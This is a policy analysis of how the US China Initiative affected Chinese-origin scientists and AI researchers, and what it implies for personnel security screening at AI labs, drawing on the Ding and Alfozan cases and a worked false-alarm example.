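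In 2019, NIH began investigating Jane Wu, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University who was then part of six active NIH grants. She always denied wrongdoing, NPR (2026) reported, and prosecutors never charged her. Wu died by suicide in July 2024, and her estate sued Northwestern. In July 2026 a judge in Illinois let eight of the nine counts go ahead, including discrimination on the basis of national origin, false imprisonment and medical malpractice, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Judge Largely Denies Northwestern’s Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The ruling lets the estate gather evidence but does not decide whether its allegations are true.

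In a statement quoted in *Pandora's Box*, Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, later acknowledged that government actions had unintentionally created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers. She did not concede that NIH had singled them out.

### Fear among scientists who stayed

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on scientists' fear. It surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. Of those who answered, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want this.

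Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Both fears were reasonable given disclosure cases such as those against Hu and Tao.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin faculty as a whole. The sample was not random, so worried people may have been more likely to take part, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Xie and colleagues warned that both biases exaggerate the Initiative's harm, although two similar surveys had produced similar results. The timing may also have affected the answers, because the survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, when Lieber was convicted, prosecutors dropped the Chen case and the Initiative ended.

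Even so, 89% of respondents wanted to contribute to US leadership in science. Many people who think about leaving a country never do, so the 61% figure measures unhappiness but is a poor predictor of how many will leave.

### How many left

Xie and colleagues counted actual moves by tracking scientists with Chinese surnames who first published from a US institution and later listed one abroad. Their 2022 draft mentions more than 2.3 million papers, while the published version gives more than 200 million, about the size of the whole database they used. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the published results, puts departures at 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%, so moves there roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to about 1,760 a year.

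According to the same summary, departures rose by 75% after the Initiative began. The Initiative cannot account for all of that increase, because returns to China were already rising fast. By 2018, returns among junior scientists were four to five times their 2005–2010 level, and returns among experienced scientists (those with at least 25 publications) were three to four times theirs. By 2021, both groups had reached five to six times their 2005–2010 level outside the life sciences, so the change of pace after 2018 is clearer among experienced scientists. In the life sciences, returns slowed among junior scientists but increased among experienced ones, who were more likely to hold grants that NIH could examine.

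The method also counts Chinese doctoral students who publish in the United States and then go home as planned. As American universities trained more Chinese students, the number of such moves would have grown even without the investigations. The count has no comparison group, such as Chinese scientists in Canada or Indian scientists in the United States, that would help separate what drove scientists out of the United States from what drew them to China.

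Xie and colleagues acknowledged that only a very small share of Chinese American scientists went back to China. The pandemic may have kept some from leaving. One respondent, a US citizen who had won a prestigious early-career grant, wrote that he had quit his academic job over an "anti-Chinese atmosphere" and that his family would have left for good if travel had been possible.

### Papers, citations and grants

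Jia and colleagues studied 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and a comparison group of 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. They compared how each group's output changed after 2018, so a shock that hit both groups equally, such as a general fall in funding, would cancel out.

The China-linked scientists' output of biomedical papers fell by about 2% relative to the comparison group, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%. Their output in other fields rose slightly, so their total output fell by only about 1%. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the China-linked scientists were doing less important work or because others had become less willing to cite them.

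Even if all 273 scientists NIH investigated were in the China-linked group, they would make up less than 1% of it, so the losses must have come mainly from people NIH never investigated. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese institutions, which meant losing access to laboratories, equipment and good students. Some thought they had to choose between American grants and Chinese colleagues, because any reporting mistake might attract intense scrutiny. The few who felt little effect were not of Chinese heritage.

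*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered all the sciences and engineering and also examined funding. It matched 6,926 scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had collaborated only with other countries. After 2018, the China-linked group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group. The drop in funding from all sources was 10.8%, but the evidence for it was weaker.

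Li and colleagues could not tell whether these scientists applied for fewer grants or agencies rejected more of their applications. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that some stopped applying. If so, part of the lost funding was money that lawful researchers chose not to seek because they feared the conditions attached to it. Scientists who moved to new topics lost less federal funding on average, but moving did little or nothing to reduce the loss for those who were junior, of Asian descent or in sensitive fields.

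By the end of 2021, 92% of the China-linked group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. The two groups had not differed significantly before 2019. These figures track publishing, not emigration. A scientist who moved to Beijing and kept publishing would still count as active, while one who took a job at a secretive American company might not. The losses were concentrated in fields including engineering and computing, where such jobs are common.

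### Other possible causes

None of these studies isolates the effect of the China Initiative. It began in 2018, as did the NIH letter and new restrictions on Chinese students' visas, and yearly data cannot separate their effects. Jia and colleagues found larger losses in fields that depended more on NIH money, which suggests that the inquiries contributed. But the pattern was even stronger in fields with more Chinese collaboration, which suggests that worsening US-China relations also contributed a good deal.

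The pandemic may also explain part of the decline. It cannot explain all of it, because Jia and colleagues saw the decline begin in 2019, before Covid. But most of the period they studied after the NIH letter fell during the pandemic, and China's border controls were unusually strict and lasted until 2023. The pandemic may therefore have disrupted a scientist with partners in Shanghai more than one with partners in London, and the comparison group cannot correct for that.

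Some of the change came before the Initiative. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US PhD program between 2016 and 2019. More of them went to other English-speaking countries, so the attraction of China is not the main explanation. Visa trouble and the US political mood are at least as plausible as fear of prosecution, which was probably a remote worry for someone who had not yet started a doctorate.

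Hostility outside the laboratory also put pressure on scientists. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 83% of respondents had been insulted in a nonprofessional setting in the past year. When asked why they felt unsafe as researchers, they cited anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%). The investigations very likely did damage, since scientists named them as a reason for changing their plans, but nobody has shown what share of the lost papers, grants and people was due to the China Initiative alone.

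### Where Chinese-born AI researchers work

The most prominent AI scientist to leave the United States was Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision center at UCLA. He announced in 2019 that he planned to return to China, and he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Xie and colleagues connect his move to the Initiative, but their source is a pseudonymous Chinese article that sarcastically thanked Donald Trump for sending such scientists home. The article is good evidence of how people in China saw the move, but not of why Zhu made it.

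Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, tried to find a broader loss in computer science. He profiled 1,078 professors of Chinese descent at 108 US universities and found that almost half had started within the previous seven years, which he took as a sign that older colleagues had left. But he used data from 2024 alone and did not count departures. His figures show that the group had grown by about 10% a year since 2000. At that rate, about half would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left. He also found that nearly half of the new professors in 2024 worked on AI, so universities were still hiring in the field.

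Most of the established researchers have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) took a random sample of papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, and tracked the 100 authors who had a first degree from China and were working or studying at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

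The 2025 rate was close to the earlier norm. *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* cites research from CSET, a Georgetown University center, which found that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed American AI doctorates through 2018 stayed for at least five years. The 2025 rate comes from a sample of only 100 people, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but even a sample that small would have clearly shown a mass exodus.

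A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten who went back was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. In a June 2026 Hoover Institution study, Johnston and Zegart examined 356 authors of papers by DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company. Eighty had once had a US affiliation, and most of those were now in China. Because the sample came from a Chinese company's papers, that is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave America. A more informative finding is that more than half of the authors with known careers had never worked or studied outside China.

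The clearer change is among people starting their careers, many of whom no longer come to the United States. In March 2026 The Economist repeated the earlier NeurIPS analyses for the 2025 conference.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half | Half |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
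| Those with a first degree from China who remained there | About a third | 58% | 68% |

The Economist also found that 28% of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree had returned to China by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. This is compatible with the 87% who stayed, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's figure includes recent graduates and people who studied in other countries. The NeurIPS table probably overstates how far the workforce has shifted, because Chinese universities reward conference papers and leading American companies now publish less.

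American AI companies still employ many researchers from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including staff outside research, had at least one Chinese degree. Half of the researchers at Meta's superintelligence lab were from China, according to a leaked staff list.

The young researchers who had moved back told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families. Some still thought the United States had the better research environment. But suspicion continues to affect who can come to the United States. In 2025, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to Chinese institutions.

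## The precedent applied to security screening at AI labs

AI companies hold valuable secrets, and a jury has already convicted one engineer of taking some, whereas prosecutors in the professors' cases had no evidence of stolen secrets.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help develop the data centers where it trains large AI models. In the spring of 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Over about a year he moved 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to the government's count in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says more than 2,000 pages,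 presumably because it counts only material containing trade secrets. Those pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a talent program in Shanghai, and that December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

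Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on August 20 and let the theft convictions stand. The main problem was that prosecutors had told the jury the thefts occurred between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. They later argued that he had planned to work with them from the start, and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

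A better-argued case might therefore have gone further, but Chhabria also found the link to the state weak in itself. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give the government the secrets. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

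On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

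In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities linked to a Chinese start-up investor. The law it used covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from major trade-secret theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge acquitted him of it.

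Google lost control of its files whether Ding meant them for Beijing or for his own start-up, so a company has good reason to guard against theft without first proving a link to a state. But asking about talent programs at hiring would not have exposed Ding, because he applied to one only after he had finished copying the files. Monitoring uploads to personal accounts might have caught him, and so might a check on outside work, since he was acting as chief executive of a Chinese company by early 2023. A ban on Chinese nationals would also have stopped him, but it would have excluded every other Chinese engineer at Google too.

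### Foreign staff at AI labs in 2026

In June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." A week later, on June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which cut foreign employees off from both models. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, describes both steps.

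Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and locked out its own foreign-person employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after negotiations, but only for those two models. It could impose similar controls on another company's next model.

The order relied on an established idea in export law, the deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country. Permanent residents are not foreign persons under this law, so a Chinese engineer with a green card can have access that a colleague on a work visa cannot have.

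According to Khawam and Schnabel, the technology news outlet The Information reported that officials had also floated a broader measure, barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

In October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no authority to use. Prosecutors later said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to fly out after the arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked a family trip for his paternity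 leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026).

The only charge reported by late November was using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

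On November 24 a magistrate judge, Alex Tse, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The defense said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reported that OpenAI said after the arrest it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), source code or customer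 data.

Companies have meanwhile been expanding their own security teams. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, 2026). OpenAI staff were already raising concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

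### Barring people by nationality

The best argument for a ban is that vetting looks for signs of disloyalty, and an employee who poses a risk may show none. Someone with a clean record can become a risk later if a government threatens relatives at home. A company cannot predict such a threat, but it can use nationality to tell roughly which employees have relatives within that government's reach. Once someone has copied a model's weights, the company cannot get them back. A ban also treats everyone in a group alike, so the company doesn't have to accuse anyone.

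US senators took this approach to the national laboratories in a January 2026 letter. The federal government funds these research laboratories and can set terms for entering them, so it is easier to justify this approach there than at a private company. After Alfozan's arrest, Anduril's Palmer Luckey and the venture capitalist Shaun Maguire argued that the technology industry should focus on hiring US citizens. Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

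A ban would still miss some thieves. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area. Some of the technology he stole was for detecting nuclear missile launches. A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison, the Justice Department announced. A rule based on export law would not have covered Alfozan either, if his lawyers are right that he has been a permanent resident since 2020. Employers could also exclude permanent residents and dual citizens, but that would shut out many more people who have made their lives in the United States.

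The larger harm is the loss of talent. Only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers are American, according to Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team, who called in April for a faster route to citizenship for foreign staff. OpenAI has an interest in being able to hire them, but independent figures from CSET also show heavy reliance on people from abroad, with about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban on using frontier models would probably amount to dismissal for many of these researchers, since someone who cannot use a company's best model can hardly help build the next one.

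### Vetting by access and conduct

Khawam and Schnabel would let most foreign staff keep working and concentrate checks on the few who could do the most damage. Defense contractors and chip manufacturers already manage deemed exports with technology control plans, written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. For AI labs, the plan would grade vetting by access:

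| What the employee can do | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Check of legal status and government lists |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking abilities | Review of travel, contacts and financial ties involving certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | More rigorous review, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

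Labs would also have to log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Other industries need only record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file. Some jobs would still require a license for each foreign employee. Chinese nationals would have the most difficulty, because no license exception covers them and the separate rules on military technology include a policy of denying them licenses. Khawam and Schnabel would exclude them from certain weapons-related tests but not from models in general.

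This plan fits the Ding case better than a ban does, because it covers what employees do after they are hired. But it is less neutral than it appears, because a review of travel to China and contact with people there will flag someone who visits their parents every year. Unless reviewers can distinguish family ties from suspicious ones, the middle tier could bring back much of the nationality test.

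Keeping screening secret is also difficult. California requires an employer who commissions an investigative report on someone to disclose the inquiry, obtain written consent and offer the person a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that companies should not have to share counterintelligence assessments with job candidates. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and give labs only a recommendation. They also think Congress could override the state requirements for a narrow set of jobs.

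Investigators have good reasons not to tell a real spy what they know. But under the same secrecy, an innocent employee could lose access because of a mistake that neither the employee nor the company can see. Li Wang, the Connecticut professor in the NIH inquiries, won her case because she could take her university's decision to an arbitrator. A secret recommendation would need a similar review, perhaps by someone with a security clearance, but Khawam and Schnabel do not propose one.

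Their claim that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions also looks wrong. The Economist found that 68% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China were still in China in 2025. Their case for keeping foreign talent does not need the higher number, since even if only some of the remaining third work in the US, that is still many researchers to lose.

### Who invokes the China Initiative

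Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, cites the China Initiative in a warning against broad restrictions. The warning deserves attention because universities saw the program's effects firsthand, though they also have an interest in opposing restrictions because they depend on foreign students and staff. Chu, Hirono and the Asian American Scholar Forum also cite the program, but they were mainly opposing its revival at the Justice Department.

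Khawam and Schnabel reach a similar conclusion without mentioning the Initiative. They object to treating every foreign national as "a presumptive risk" because doing so would drive researchers to competitors. Mulligan's argument for foreign staff, as reported, is also about talent. These arguments do not depend on the China Initiative, so they are not evidence that it is the right precedent.

### How well the comparison holds

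The comparison fits best where nationality is used as a proxy for risk. The June order applied to every foreign person at Anthropic, whatever their job or record. It contained no accusations, but a foreign researcher could reasonably conclude that the government might end their work at any time.

A second similarity is that the rules are vague. The judge in Anming Hu's case found too little evidence that Hu understood a NASA restriction to cover his job in Beijing. AI staff face a harder version of this problem because a lab cannot always know in advance whether a model's answer will count as controlled technology. If the government punishes mistakes under such rules, careful people may avoid useful work, much as some scientists stopped applying for federal grants.

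AI researchers can also leave, or decide not to come. China recruits through programs such as Qiming, including foreigners with no ties to the country. Most established Chinese-born researchers have stayed so far, but fewer young ones are coming. Harsh screening would therefore probably hurt a company's future hiring more than its retention of current staff, and little of that damage would show up in its resignation figures.

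The Alfozan case partly resembles the Initiative's cases. Senior officials presented the arrest as a defense against foreign threats, and six weeks later prosecutors still had not brought an espionage charge. But secretly recording executives would be serious misconduct regardless of who the recordings were for, while leaving a second job off a form often is not. Prosecutors may still find more evidence.

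The China Initiative comparison is weaker for secrets because a lab's unreleased weights and chip designs can be trade secrets, unlike most university research. A lab that does no screening therefore takes a real risk of theft. Seven theft convictions against Ding have so far survived, while judges overturned every conviction against Franklin Tao.

An employer can also act without accusing anyone of a crime. It can block uploads to personal accounts or require two people to approve a transfer of weights, and apply these rules to every employee. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) includes interviews with researchers who drew a similar lesson from the Alfozan case and called for tighter controls on employee access. Such measures do not depend on guessing who is loyal, and they would work equally well against a thief born in the United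 States.

Prosecutors had to prove their cases in public, which exposed the weak ones. NIH and the universities investigated scientists without that safeguard, and many more scientists lost their jobs through their inquiries than through the prosecutions. AI labs, as employers, could also act without proving a case in public, so the NIH inquiries are probably the closer precedent for their screening.

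### False alarms in an invented company

Even an accurate check will mostly flag innocent people if spies are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and its check catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the check is probably better than any real one. On average, it would flag 1.8 spies (90% of 2) and about 100 innocent people (5% of 1,998).

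The company could then run a second check on those 102 people. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, the average results are as follows:

| | Spies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 2 | 1,998 | 2,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 1.8 | 99.9 | 101.7 |
| Flagged by both checks | 1.6 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

If a flag leads only to a second review, the first check is useful. At ten hours a person, the review takes about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of one employee's time. About 95 innocent people go back to work, perhaps without ever losing access. The second review does slightly raise the chance of missing a spy.

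If the company dismisses everyone at the first flag, it loses about 55 innocent employees for every spy it removes, whereas acting only after both checks would reduce that to about three and still catch most of the spies. The size of the threat is therefore not by itself a reason to skip the second review, even if someone who thinks that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe might accept the larger loss.

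Indicting people in response to a flag is worse still. Each of the 100 innocent people could face arrest, legal bills and a long wait to be cleared. Gang Chen waited a year for prosecutors to drop a case they could have checked before charging him. A flag that is right about 2% of the time can justify asking more questions, but it is far from proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence from the first. If both count family in China as a warning sign, they will tend to flag the same innocent people. Suppose 400 employees have close relatives there and nearly all the false alarms involve them. The check would then wrongly flag about a quarter of them, even though its error rate for the whole company is 5%.
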